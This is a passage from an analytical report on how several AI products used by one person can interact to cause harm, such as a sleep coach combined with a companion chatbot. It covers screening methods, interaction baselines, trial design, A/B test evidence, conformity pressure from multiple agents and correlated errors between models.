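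*Preclude2*, by Preum, Mondol and colleagues, describes a later version of the program that adds instructions from drug leaflets and logs of daily activity, so it can compare advice with what a person does. For example, a log may show that a patient ate breakfast less than half an hour after taking a thyroid drug, against the leaflet's instructions. The program found 89% of such conflicts. The same method might catch the conflict between the sleep coach's planned bedtime and a phone log that shows chats after one in the morning.

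Opposed goals are easier to find when both systems follow written rules. In *Automated conflict resolution for patients with multiple morbidity*, Litchfield, Turner and colleagues (2022) translated parts of two UK care guidelines, one for arthritis and one for a chronic lung disease, into logical statements. A program then searched for points where a patient could not follow both. It found conflicts between drugs, and between advice to exercise more and advice to limit exertion. A panel of clinicians confirmed that the alerts were relevant. This approach would suit a sleep coach with fixed rules, but a companion app that runs on a language model has no complete set of rules to translate.

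### Simulated users in place of a simulated body

EyePhy depended on a simulator that physiologists had built from more than 20 years of published measurements. No comparable simulator appears to exist for mood, belief or habit. The nearest substitute is a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person. Developers already use simulated users to test chat assistants, so an evaluator could in principle have one use both a sleep coach and a companion and observe the combined effects. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated and real users in interactive settings. Two larger comparisons in 2026 both found wide gaps between simulated and real users.

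*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 user simulators with real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. The researchers gave each simulator the user's goal from each real conversation and had it talk to an assistant. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. The main score is zero when the two distributions match and rises as they diverge. On coding, the best simulator scored 0.246, while two sets of real users differed by only 0.028. On writing, the best score was 0.411, from a simulator whose training data overlapped with the test, while two sets of real users differed by 0.020.

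Simulated users are also too agreeable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators gave all their information at the start, seldom objected to the assistant's mistakes, and rated the service too highly. Newer models may do better, but within most model families, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike simulators.

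An agreeable simulated user would be a poor test of the sleep coach. It would probably get up as advised, read a few pages and go back to bed, and the evaluator would see no problem. Both studies also covered single conversations, whereas the example user's sleep deteriorated over a month. For now, simulated users are better for suggesting how a pair of systems might go wrong than for estimating how likely or serious the harm is.

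A simpler substitute uses EyePhy's declarations without its simulator. For each system, the supplier or a helper writes down whether it tends to raise or lower a few things that matter to the person, such as sleep, free time, money and contact with other people. Two systems deserve a closer look if they push the same thing in opposite directions or both reduce it. This would flag the sleep coach and companion A, because the coach's strict early weeks and the companion's late chats both reduce sleep. The pair would be flagged only if the coach's supplier admits that the early weeks reduce sleep.

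### Too many warnings

Drug interaction checkers fail mainly by warning too often, so doctors learn to dismiss the warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of interaction alerts.

Most overrides are reasonable. At a large Belgian hospital, a doctor who wants to override an alert about a "very severe" combination must type a reason and enter a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 of these alerts in two years, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. Half of all the alerts concerned two drugs against blood clots. The software warned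 doctors who prescribed both within a week of each other, even when the patient was switching from one to the other. The patient was still receiving both drugs in only 1.1% of the overrides that pharmacists reviewed for this combination.

Tukukino and colleagues found a similar result in a Swedish study that examined individual patients. Two doctors reviewed 405 alerts for 274 older people and judged that 35 of the alerts (9%) needed further action. In most other cases, the patient's own doctor was already monitoring the risk, or the alert did not matter for that patient. None of the 199 alerts graded B needed further action, compared with 31 of the 197 graded C and four of the nine graded D.

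Ignoring warnings can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the US primary care providers who dismissed alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

A screen can drop many irrelevant warnings if it uses details about the person. Preum and colleagues found 49 conflicts between a food shopping app and a weight loss app when they ignored the user's circumstances, but only six that applied to a user with gluten intolerance. For AI systems, the inventory has similar details, including when the person uses each system and what it can do without asking. These details matter even more for AI systems because most people have no one like a pharmacist to sort the warnings for them. If a screen flagged all 15 of the example user's pairs and its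 warnings were as relevant as the Swedish ones, only one or two would deserve action.

### The example user's 15 pairs

The screen below covers whether a pair has a specific route to harm, how bad the harm could be, and whether the inventory shows enough use for it to happen. The last step is to check whether changing a setting or looking at a record would settle the matter without a test. The routes come from reasoning about what each product does, so they have the same standing as the BNF's theoretical warnings.

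| Pair | Possible route to harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep coach and companion A | The coach gets the user up, late chats reduce sleep, and the coach shortens the time in bed | Test |
| Sleep coach and video feed | The user may open the feed after getting up, and the next video starts by itself | Test |
| Companion A and video feed | A user who gives up one at night may turn to the other | Test |
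| Companion A and companion B | Both do the same job, for 140 minutes a day in total | Ask about time with other people |
| Sleep coach and companion B | B can send notifications while the user is trying to sleep | Mute B at night |
| Sleep coach and finance agent | A tired user may overlook a mistaken transfer | Lower the transfer limit |
| General assistant and finance agent | An email summary may leave out a warning from the bank | Check which address the bank uses |
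| Video feed and finance agent | Adverts encourage spending while the agent moves money into savings | Check for overdrafts |
| Companion A and finance agent | The agent may pay for extras that the user has not noticed | Check the bills |
| Companion B and finance agent | The same as for companion A | Check the bills |
| General assistant and sleep coach | The assistant may contradict the coach if the user asks about sleep | No action |
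| General assistant and companion A | Nothing specific | No action |
| General assistant and companion B | Nothing specific | No action |
| General assistant and video feed | Only general competition for time | No action |
| Companion B and video feed | Only general competition for time | No action |

The sleep coach and companion A are the pair most worth testing together. The phone's log shows nearly two hours of chat after one in the morning, the possible harm includes a car crash, and many of the coach's other customers may also have a companion app. The result could lead the coach's supplier to recommend particular activities at night, or to stop shortening a user's time in bed when they have been on their phone.

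There is less reason to test the coach with the video feed, because the inventory lists 75 minutes of viewing a day but not when it happens. If the log shows that the user watches only before dinner, evaluators can drop this pair from the list. Companion A and the feed would still be worth testing together, because stopping the late chats may do little good if the user watches videos instead.

These tests should use volunteers who are not already in danger, which rules out the example user. Someone who has fallen asleep while driving should stop driving, see a doctor, pause the coach's cuts to their time in bed, and keep the phone out of reach at night.

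All three pairs come from the same three systems, which have only eight on/off combinations. Testing all eight would also reveal a harm that screening pairs cannot detect because it appears only when the coach, the companion and the feed are present together. It would still miss harms that appear only when all three systems in one of the other 19 groups of three are present.

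## Designing an experiment on a combination

A trial of the sleep coach and companion A needs a no-interaction baseline to predict the effect of using both. Researchers should choose it before they see any results, because the same data can show a large interaction under one baseline and none under another.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose researchers follow four large groups for a month and count the people who fall asleep at a dangerous moment, such as while driving or cooking. The risks in this table are invented.

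| | Without companion | With companion |
|---|---|---|
| Without coach | 2% | 4% |
| With coach | 6% | 12% |

The simplest baseline adds the extra risks. The companion alone adds 2 percentage points to the background risk of 2%, and the coach alone adds 4, so the predicted risk for people with both is 8%. Their actual risk is 12%, so the interaction is 4 percentage points. A multiplicative baseline multiplies the risk ratios instead. The companion doubles the risk and the coach triples it, so the predicted risk for people with both is six times the background risk, or 12%. This equals their actual risk, so there is no interaction on this baseline.

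Pharmacologists often use Bliss independence, named after Chester Bliss, who wrote about mixtures of poisons in 1939. It treats the two systems as separate causes, each with its own chance of harming someone the other hasn't harmed. In this example, 98% of people escape harm with neither system, 96% with the companion and 94% with the coach. Of the people who would escape harm with neither system, 96/98 still escape with the companion and 94/98 with the coach. With both, the share who escape is 98% × 96/98 × 94/98, or about 92.1%, so the predicted risk is 7.9%. This is close to the additive prediction because, at low risks, two independent causes rarely harm the same person.

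*What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) gives the usual form of the Bliss rule, which adds the two effects and subtracts their product. That form assumes that nothing happens without the drugs. Applying it directly to risks of 4% and 6% would predict 9.8%, which counts the background risk twice.

Epidemiologists often know only relative risks, which compare each group's risk with that of people exposed to neither factor. They can still measure how far the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by using the relative excess risk due to interaction. This is the relative risk with both factors, minus the relative risk with each one alone, plus 1. Here that is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the interaction adds twice the background risk, the same 4 points as before. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* notes that the formula does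 not work for protective factors. If the companion reduced the risk on its own, researchers would first have to redefine the exposure as not having a companion.

For public health, the additive excess usually matters most because it measures the number of people affected. Giving the coach to 1,000 people who have no companion causes 40 extra cases, while giving it to 1,000 companion users causes 80. A warning about the coach would therefore prevent twice as many cases among companion users, although the coach triples the risk in both groups. Removing one system also removes the excess that depends on the pair. If people who use both gave up the companion, their risk would fall by 6 points, from 12% to 6%, even though the companion alone adds only 2. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* makes this point about smoking and asbestos, where reducing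 either exposure also reduces the lung cancer risk attributable to the other.

All of these rules can mislead when two products do the same job. Suppose that half an hour a day on companion A reduces someone's sleep by 2 minutes and a full hour reduces it by 20, because short chats fit in before bedtime and long ones do not. Companion B has the same effect, minute for minute. A person who spends half an hour on each loses 20 minutes of sleep. Adding the separate effects predicts a loss of only 4 minutes, so the other 16 look like an interaction between the products, but they result from the total time spent with chatbots.

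Loewe additivity avoids this mistake by adding doses instead of effects. It expresses each dose as a fraction of the amount that would produce the whole effect alone. If the fractions sum to one, there is no interaction. Here, 30/60 + 30/60 = 1. If companion B were twice as strong, 15 minutes of it would replace 30 minutes of companion A. The standard argument for Loewe is a "sham experiment" in which someone unknowingly combines a drug with itself. A sound rule should find no interaction, but Bliss independence can find one. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* nevertheless concludes that the two rules complement each other, because each assumes a different way for the drugs to act.

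Loewe additivity would suit companions A and B better than the companion and the coach. It also requires a dose-response curve for each product, and AI research has few of these. One comes from a trial that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users.

Pharmacologists have not settled on one baseline. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, they agreed that researchers could use either Bliss or Loewe as long as they said which. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers tend to favour whichever rule predicts the smaller effect, because the result is then more likely to look like synergy. Researchers studying AI systems should name their baseline in advance and publish the results for all four groups, so that readers can apply another rule.

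### A trial of the sleep coach and the companion

A factorial experiment assigns people at random to neither, one or both of two treatments. Medical researchers usually choose this design to answer two separate questions cheaply. They compare everyone on treatment A with everyone not on it, then do the same for treatment B, and each participant counts in both comparisons. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* recommends the design when one treatment is unlikely to change the benefit of the other. A trial of the coach and the companion has the opposite purpose, and *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that one trial generally cannot serve both purposes well, because detecting an interaction takes many more people. Factorial trials of any kind are rare. They make up less than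 1% of randomised trials, according to *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?*

The trial proposed here would recruit adults who sleep about six hours a night, want to sleep more, have no companion app and will accept any of the four assignments. It would exclude people who drive or operate machinery, and people with epilepsy or bipolar disorder, because losing sleep can make both conditions worse. Someone who insists on having the companion could still help test the coach, but could not contribute to the estimate of the interaction.

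A computer assigns equal numbers of participants to four groups, or arms. One group gets the sleep coach, one gets companion A, one gets both and one gets neither. All participants wear the same wrist sleep tracker. People without the coach get no advice from the tracker, and people without companion A agree not to install another companion. Phone logs show whether they keep to that agreement.

The main outcome is average sleep per night in the fourth week, compared with the average from two weeks of tracking before the trial. The example user's sleep took about a month to deteriorate, so a one-week trial could miss the problem. A sleep coach can reduce sleep at first and still help later, so the trial continues to the eighth week, when a further measurement shows whether people with both products recover as well as people with the coach alone.

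For minutes of sleep, adding is a reasonable baseline. It is the rule that gave an interaction of 60 minutes for the example user.

Researchers should compare the groups as the computer assigned them, whatever people then do. Comparing only people who chat after midnight would leave out one of the ways the coach does harm, because the coach is part of the reason they are awake.

Updates are harder to handle. The researchers can ask both suppliers to keep the same version for ten weeks, but a supplier may refuse or may have to fix a security flaw. Enrolling all four groups over the same period helps, because an update then reaches the groups at the same time and does not favour one of them. The estimate would still mix the effects of the old and new versions.

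The trial needs a stopping rule for each participant and another for the whole study. If someone averages less than five hours of sleep over five nights, or falls asleep during an activity where that could injure them, the researchers pause the coach's cuts to their time in bed, block the companion at night and have a clinician call. An independent committee reviews the results after each quarter of the participants reaches week four, and stops the trial if the group with both products is doing clearly worse than the others. The committee uses a strict statistical threshold because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Pausing the coach's cuts limits the sleep loss that the trial can record, so the researchers should report how many people in each group triggered the individual rule.

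### Why interactions need so many people

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect because it depends on smaller groups. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) derives this difference from the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

Suppose researchers split N people equally into four groups, and σ is the standard deviation of sleep within each group. The average sleep of n people has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

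The coach's main effect is its average effect across people with and without the companion. Researchers estimate it by comparing the N/2 people who have the coach with the N/2 who do not. The variance of the estimate is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so the standard error is 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the coach's effect among people with the companion minus its effect among people without it. It is calculated from four group averages, each over N/4 people. Its variance is therefore 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the coach's main effect.

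Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to fall to a quarter of its original size, which takes sixteen times the sample.

The next table applies these formulas to the sleep trial, assuming that σ is 60 minutes and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. This requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error. The totals allow for four equal groups.

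| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 30 minutes | 128 |
| Interaction of 60 minutes | 128 |
| Interaction of 30 minutes | 504 |
| Interaction of 15 minutes | 2,008 |

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same growth, with the total sample needed rising from 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations to 10,624 for one of 0.15. Those figures match the formula for a stricter trial, with a 1% significance threshold and a 90% chance of detecting the interaction.

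The factors of four and sixteen depend on what "main effect" means. If it means the coach's effect in people who have no companion, only half of the participants contribute to the estimate, and the factors fall to two and eight. The assumption that interactions are smaller than main effects may also be wrong. The example user loses 20 minutes to the coach without the companion and 80 with it, an average of 50. The interaction is 60, which is larger than the main effect.

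Planning for 128 people on that basis would be a mistake. The combination went badly wrong for the example user, but many people would get up at one in the morning and read. If only one in four reacted like the example user and the rest showed no interaction, the average interaction would be 15 minutes and the trial would need about 2,000 people.

A small trial can mislead even when it detects an interaction. Gelman describes a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect. If the interaction is half the size of that effect, the study has only a 10% chance of detecting it. When the estimated interaction does reach statistical significance, it is on average more than three times the true value.

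Rare outcomes need even larger samples. With the invented risks of 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%, detecting the 4-point additive interaction would take about 4,300 people. If every risk were a tenth as large, it would take about 47,000. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) shows that with yes-or-no outcomes, the chance of detecting one treatment's effect depends on how well the other treatment works. For these reasons, the proposed trial measures minutes of sleep and records accidents only for safety.

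### Designs for more systems or fewer people

A factorial trial can cover more than two systems without needing more people for each estimate. If researchers randomise all six of the example user's systems at once, every participant contributes to the estimate of every pairwise interaction, and the standard error remains 4σ/√N. But the researchers would have to run 64 set-ups, some of which few people would accept. With 15 pairs to check, a false positive is also likely unless they use a stricter significance threshold.

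A fractional factorial reduces the number of set-ups by leaving some out according to a pattern. For the coach, companion A and the video feed, half of the eight set-ups would be the three with a single system and the one with all three. Researchers could then estimate each system's effect, but they could not tell the coach's effect apart from an interaction between the companion and the feed, which is the kind of effect the study is meant to detect. With six systems, 32 well-chosen set-ups can separate all 15 pairwise interactions if interactions among four or more systems are negligible, but 16 set-ups are too few. Using fewer set-ups does not reduce the number of people needed, because precision still depends on the total number of people.

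Software testers use a design that needs fewer set-ups, called a covering array. Every pair of systems appears at least once in each of its four states: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Six set-ups are enough for up to ten systems, so they cover all 15 of the example user's pairs.

| Set-up | General assistant | Companion A | Companion B | Sleep coach | Video feed | Finance agent |
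|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | Off | On | Off | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | Off | On | On | On |

A tester could run these set-ups on a spare phone with dummy accounts. If the general assistant always hid the finance agent's payment warnings, the tester would see this in set-ups 1 and 3, but would need a few more runs to work out which pair caused it.

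Covering arrays find failures that a particular combination reliably triggers. They do not estimate average effects, because most pairs appear together in only one or two set-ups and other systems change at the same time. They would also miss the example user's problem, which took a month to develop and depended on what the user chose to do at night.

Someone who wants to test their own systems could run a single-person crossover trial, switching between set-ups in random order. For the coach and companion A, they could spend two weeks in each of the four set-ups and then repeat all four, which takes 16 weeks. If sleep varies by 60 minutes from night to night and each night is independent of the last, the 112 nights are enough to detect an interaction of about 64 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from one person, but it applies to that person, while the average from a trial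 of many people may not.

Nights are not independent, however. Someone who has slept badly for two weeks starts the next period tired, which researchers call a carry-over effect. Discarding the first week of each period reduces this effect but leaves only 56 nights, which raises the smallest detectable interaction to about 90 minutes. A companion's memory is harder to clear than a drug. If it has stored the fact that the user is awake at one in the morning, it will keep that information through a two-week break unless the user deletes the history. A model update halfway through could also be mistaken for an effect of the set-up. The example user should not try this until their sleep has recovered.

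Micro-randomised trials randomly switch small features on and off many times for each person. On each night of an eight-week trial, a computer could randomly decide whether the coach suggests a specific book instead of "something quiet", and separately whether the phone blocks the companion after eleven. With 100 people, the trial would give 5,600 nights of data. If the suggestion helps only on nights when the companion is available, the two features interact.

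This design suits effects that appear the same night. It reveals little about loneliness or dependence that builds up over months, because each person goes through every condition and stays in each one only briefly before switching. Researchers also need control over both products. A phone's settings can block the companion, but changing the coach's advice requires its supplier to cooperate.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

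The closest published experiment varied two features of one product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

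Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1.0 to 27.7. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes, and those using text averaged 4.4. The March 2025 version of the paper reports small differences between the groups after adjusting for time spent. Compared with text, emotional dependence on the chatbot was 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging voice. Loneliness was 0.04 and 0.03 points lower, respectively, on a four-point scale. Loneliness was 0.03 points higher with personal topics than with open-ended ones, and dependence was 0.06 points lower.

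There are two reasons to be cautious about these differences. The assigned mode changed how long people used the chatbot, so adjusting for that time removes part of the mode's effect and may introduce bias. The reported p-value of 0.005 also looks too low. With about 327 people per mode, a difference of 0.04 points could reach that value only if the adjustments explained more than 90% of the variation in final loneliness, which is a lot for questionnaires taken a month apart.

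Fang and colleagues used a factorial design, but their main results don't report whether mode and topic interacted. They tested instead whether the effects of each changed with daily use. Among people who used the chatbot longer, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot each day, and people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

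The trial was also too small to find a modest interaction between mode and topic. Comparing two modes and two topics involves four groups, or about 436 people. With that many people, the smallest detectable interaction under the formula above is 0.54 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on the loneliness scale. If adjusting for initial loneliness halved the variation, it would still be about 0.2 points, roughly five times the largest reported difference in loneliness between modes or topics.

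The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. A trial of two systems needs a group that uses neither, because the interaction can't be calculated without that baseline.

About 35% of the participants also used assistants such as Gemini or Claude more than a few times a week, and 28.5% had used a companion chatbot at some point. Those with companion experience ended the study more dependent on ChatGPT. The study did not assign that experience at random, so it may only be a sign that someone becomes attached to chatbots easily. A trial that randomly assigned both the assistant and the companion could distinguish this from an effect of the companion itself.

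### What overlapping A/B tests found

In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users a changed version of its product and compares them with users of the existing version. Large technology companies already run hundreds of these tests at once, so one person may be in several, and researchers can check whether the changes interact.

Most searches for interactions between simultaneous A/B tests find few. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* reports an analysis of four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For a single day, the analysts checked every pair of tests on every metric to see whether one test's effect depended on the other. Three products showed no interactions beyond what chance would produce. The fourth showed them in about one in 50,000 combinations of a pair and a metric, and none of those involved a change that clearly helped one group and clearly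 harmed the other.

An e-commerce company's data look different. In *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2024) studied 27 tests across nearly 1.8 billion visits. For each test, they examined the 50 other changes that visitors most often met during the same visit. On average, 21.4% of these changes interacted significantly with the main change, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Accounting for these overlaps significantly changed the estimated effect in 71% of the tests.

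Part of the gap comes from differences in method. Microsoft corrected for the huge number of comparisons and included pairs of tests with little connection to each other. Abbasi and colleagues looked at the changes that overlapped most and recorded whether each visitor had encountered each change. Visitors who encounter a change to the checkout page are already close to buying, so some apparent interactions may reflect the kind of visit rather than the change.

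Individual interactions can be large. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, agrees that most are small but describes two overlapping tests on a LinkedIn subscription page, one of its design and one of its wording. When analysts ignored the wording test, the best redesign appeared to raise the conversion measure by 26.2%. Among users who saw the original wording, the redesign raised it by 48.6%. The best new wording alone raised it by 62.3%, and the two changes together raised it by 96.0%. Adding the separate effects predicts 110.9% and multiplying them predicts 141%, so the combination did less than either method predicts. LinkedIn transformed the measure before publishing it, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

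Another LinkedIn case is closer to the sleep coach example. Two tests changed notifications, and only 4% of the first test's control group reached the second test, compared with 21% of its treatment group. The first change had increased exposure to the second, just as the coach increased the example user's exposure to the companion. Hosseini's software flags such cases because they break an assumption behind its estimates. In an audit of roughly 50 analyses, about 4% were flagged this way. For someone who uses several AI systems, this change in exposure may be the main way the combination causes harm.

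If most changes to a product work independently, as the A/B evidence suggests, most of the example user's 15 pairs of systems probably do too. Researchers should therefore save their trials for pairs with a specific route to harm.

It offers much less reassurance about mental health or belief. Microsoft's analysis covered a single day and the e-commerce study covered visits lasting a few minutes, whereas the example user's sleep got worse over a month. The outcomes were mainly measures of product use and sales, which some harms can improve, as when a user who chats until three in the morning counts as highly engaged. Most A/B tests also compare small changes, such as a new layout, and a change that barely affects anyone can do little to alter the effect of another. Adding a companion to someone's life is a much larger treatment.

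Companies also try to prevent the worst combinations. Microsoft separates tests that its staff expect to clash, such as one that turns an advert's text red and another that turns its background red. No one does this for products from different suppliers. An average over millions of users can also hide serious harm to a few. If a combination made one user in a thousand lose an hour of sleep, the average loss across all users would be under four seconds.

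A company that runs both a chatbot and a video feed could collect better evidence from the tests it already runs. A month after the tests begin, it could send a random sample of users a short questionnaire about sleep and mood, then look for interactions in the answers. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 50,000 replies, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The sleep coach and companion A come from different suppliers, so testing them together would require the two companies to share data or an outside researcher to recruit people who use both.

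## When several systems advise or befriend the same person

A person who hears the same view from several AI systems may feel pressure to go along with it, or may take the agreement as evidence that the view is correct. Either reaction can do harm when the systems are wrong. A second system can also help by catching the first one's mistakes, but only if it tends to make different ones and the person is willing to listen.

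### An experiment with one, three or five agents

The most direct evidence on pressure comes from Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. They randomly assigned adults to chat with one, three or five AI agents, and analysed 93 or 94 of them (the paper gives both figures). The chats covered whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents supported the participant's view on one question and opposed it on the other.

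All three groups saw the same scripted arguments in the same order. Depending on the group, either a single agent presented them all or several agents took turns, so the groups differed only in the number of apparent speakers. GPT-4 added short reactions to what each participant wrote. Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after seeing the arguments.

People who talked with three agents that disagreed with them moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who talked with one such agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for two conversations totalling 24 minutes. It may be an overestimate, as significant results from small samples often are. Opinion change differed significantly on only one of the two topics.

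Five agents did not change people's opinions more than three did, although more people felt pressure to agree. Asked whether they had felt any such pressure, one person in the one-agent group said yes (3%), compared with four in the three-agent group (12%) and six in the five-agent group (20%). On a seven-point questionnaire about pressure, the five-agent group averaged 3.8 on one topic and 3.7 on the other, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for the one-agent group. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. Participants' ratings of how much the agents had informed their views did not differ significantly between groups, so Song and colleagues concluded that people conformed to fit in, not because extra agents made the arguments seem truer.

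The researchers also describe a backlash, in which more of the people facing five agents rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. They attribute it to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom. The evidence for this is weak. They did not measure reactance, and when the agents disagreed with participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how extreme their opinions became. In written answers, 37% of the five-agent group reported some change of opinion, compared with 29% of the three-agent group and 18% of the one-agent group. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average, and younger participants tended to be easier to influence.

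Agents that agreed with the participant more closely resemble chatbots that flatter their users. With five such agents, participants' opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points, compared with 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was significant, and three agents had less effect than one, so the study does not establish that the effect rises steadily with the number of agents.

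Separate products would probably exert less pressure of this kind. The agents in the experiment shared one chat window and one stance, they praised each other's points, and a host agent pointed out that they agreed. The example user's two companion apps never appear together, and neither can see the user disagree with the other. A different problem is that agreement between unconnected products may look more like independent evidence.

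### What agreement between two assistants is worth

Suppose two assistants each get 20% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions and both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and they are right on 64/68, or about 94%, of those.

If the assistants tend to fail on the same questions, their agreement means less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ:

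P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For assistants with equal error rates, ρ is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. With error rates of 20%, each square root is 0.4. A correlation of 0.6 adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6 percentage points to the 4% expected with independent errors, so both are wrong on 13.6% of questions. The share on which both are right also rises by 9.6 points, to 73.6%, because each assistant's error rate is still 20%. They agree on 87.2% of questions and are right on 73.6/87.2 ≈ 84% of those.

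| Error correlation | Assistants agree | Right when they agree | First assistant's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 89% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 84% | 32% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

When two assistants are each right 80% of the time and they agree, someone who assumes their errors are independent will believe the answer has a 94% chance of being right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is only 84%. Higher correlation also makes the assistants agree more often, so their advice feels more consistent even as their agreement becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

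The calculation applies to yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match. On an open question, such as the date of an event, two assistants with unrelated errors would rarely give the same wrong answer, so a match would be stronger evidence that the answer is right. The match would be weaker evidence if both assistants had copied the same mistaken web page, or if the person had told the second assistant what the first one said.

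### How often language models share mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. For the models' text answers, the average error correlation was 0.25, and pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The measure most relevant to users is the share of claims accepted by both models that were false, which was as high as 37%. Some of the models were far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, so a pair of commercial assistants may do better.

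Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes without any visible connection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time on one set of tests. A Google model and a model from the company Writer did so more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had announced a link between them. A user who chose these two for independent opinions would have had no way of knowing how closely their errors matched.

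Choosing a second assistant from a different model family may bring only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues examined this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models' probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

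If the first pair of correlations applied to the two assistants with 20% error rates, switching to a different family would raise the chance that an agreed answer is right from 88% to 89%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second assistant that is wrong only 10% of the time would raise it to 92%, so accuracy matters more than family in this example. However, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on the questions they got wrong. As assistants improve, a second assistant may therefore repeat a larger share of the first one's remaining errors.

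Adding more assistants also helps less than it appears to. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two votes, under the standard formula for averaging equally correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

### When the answers conflict

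The two assistants with independent errors disagree on 32 of every 100 yes/no questions, and each is right in 16 of these. Someone who always believes the second assistant gains nothing, because they correct 16 of the first's mistakes and abandon 16 of its right answers. The disagreement is useful only if it prompts them to look for better evidence, such as an official document or a professional's opinion.

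Resolving every disagreement takes 32 extra checks, half of which would show that the first assistant was right. If the two assistants' errors have a correlation of 0.6, they disagree less often, so only about 13 checks are needed, but these reveal only six or seven of the first assistant's 20 errors.

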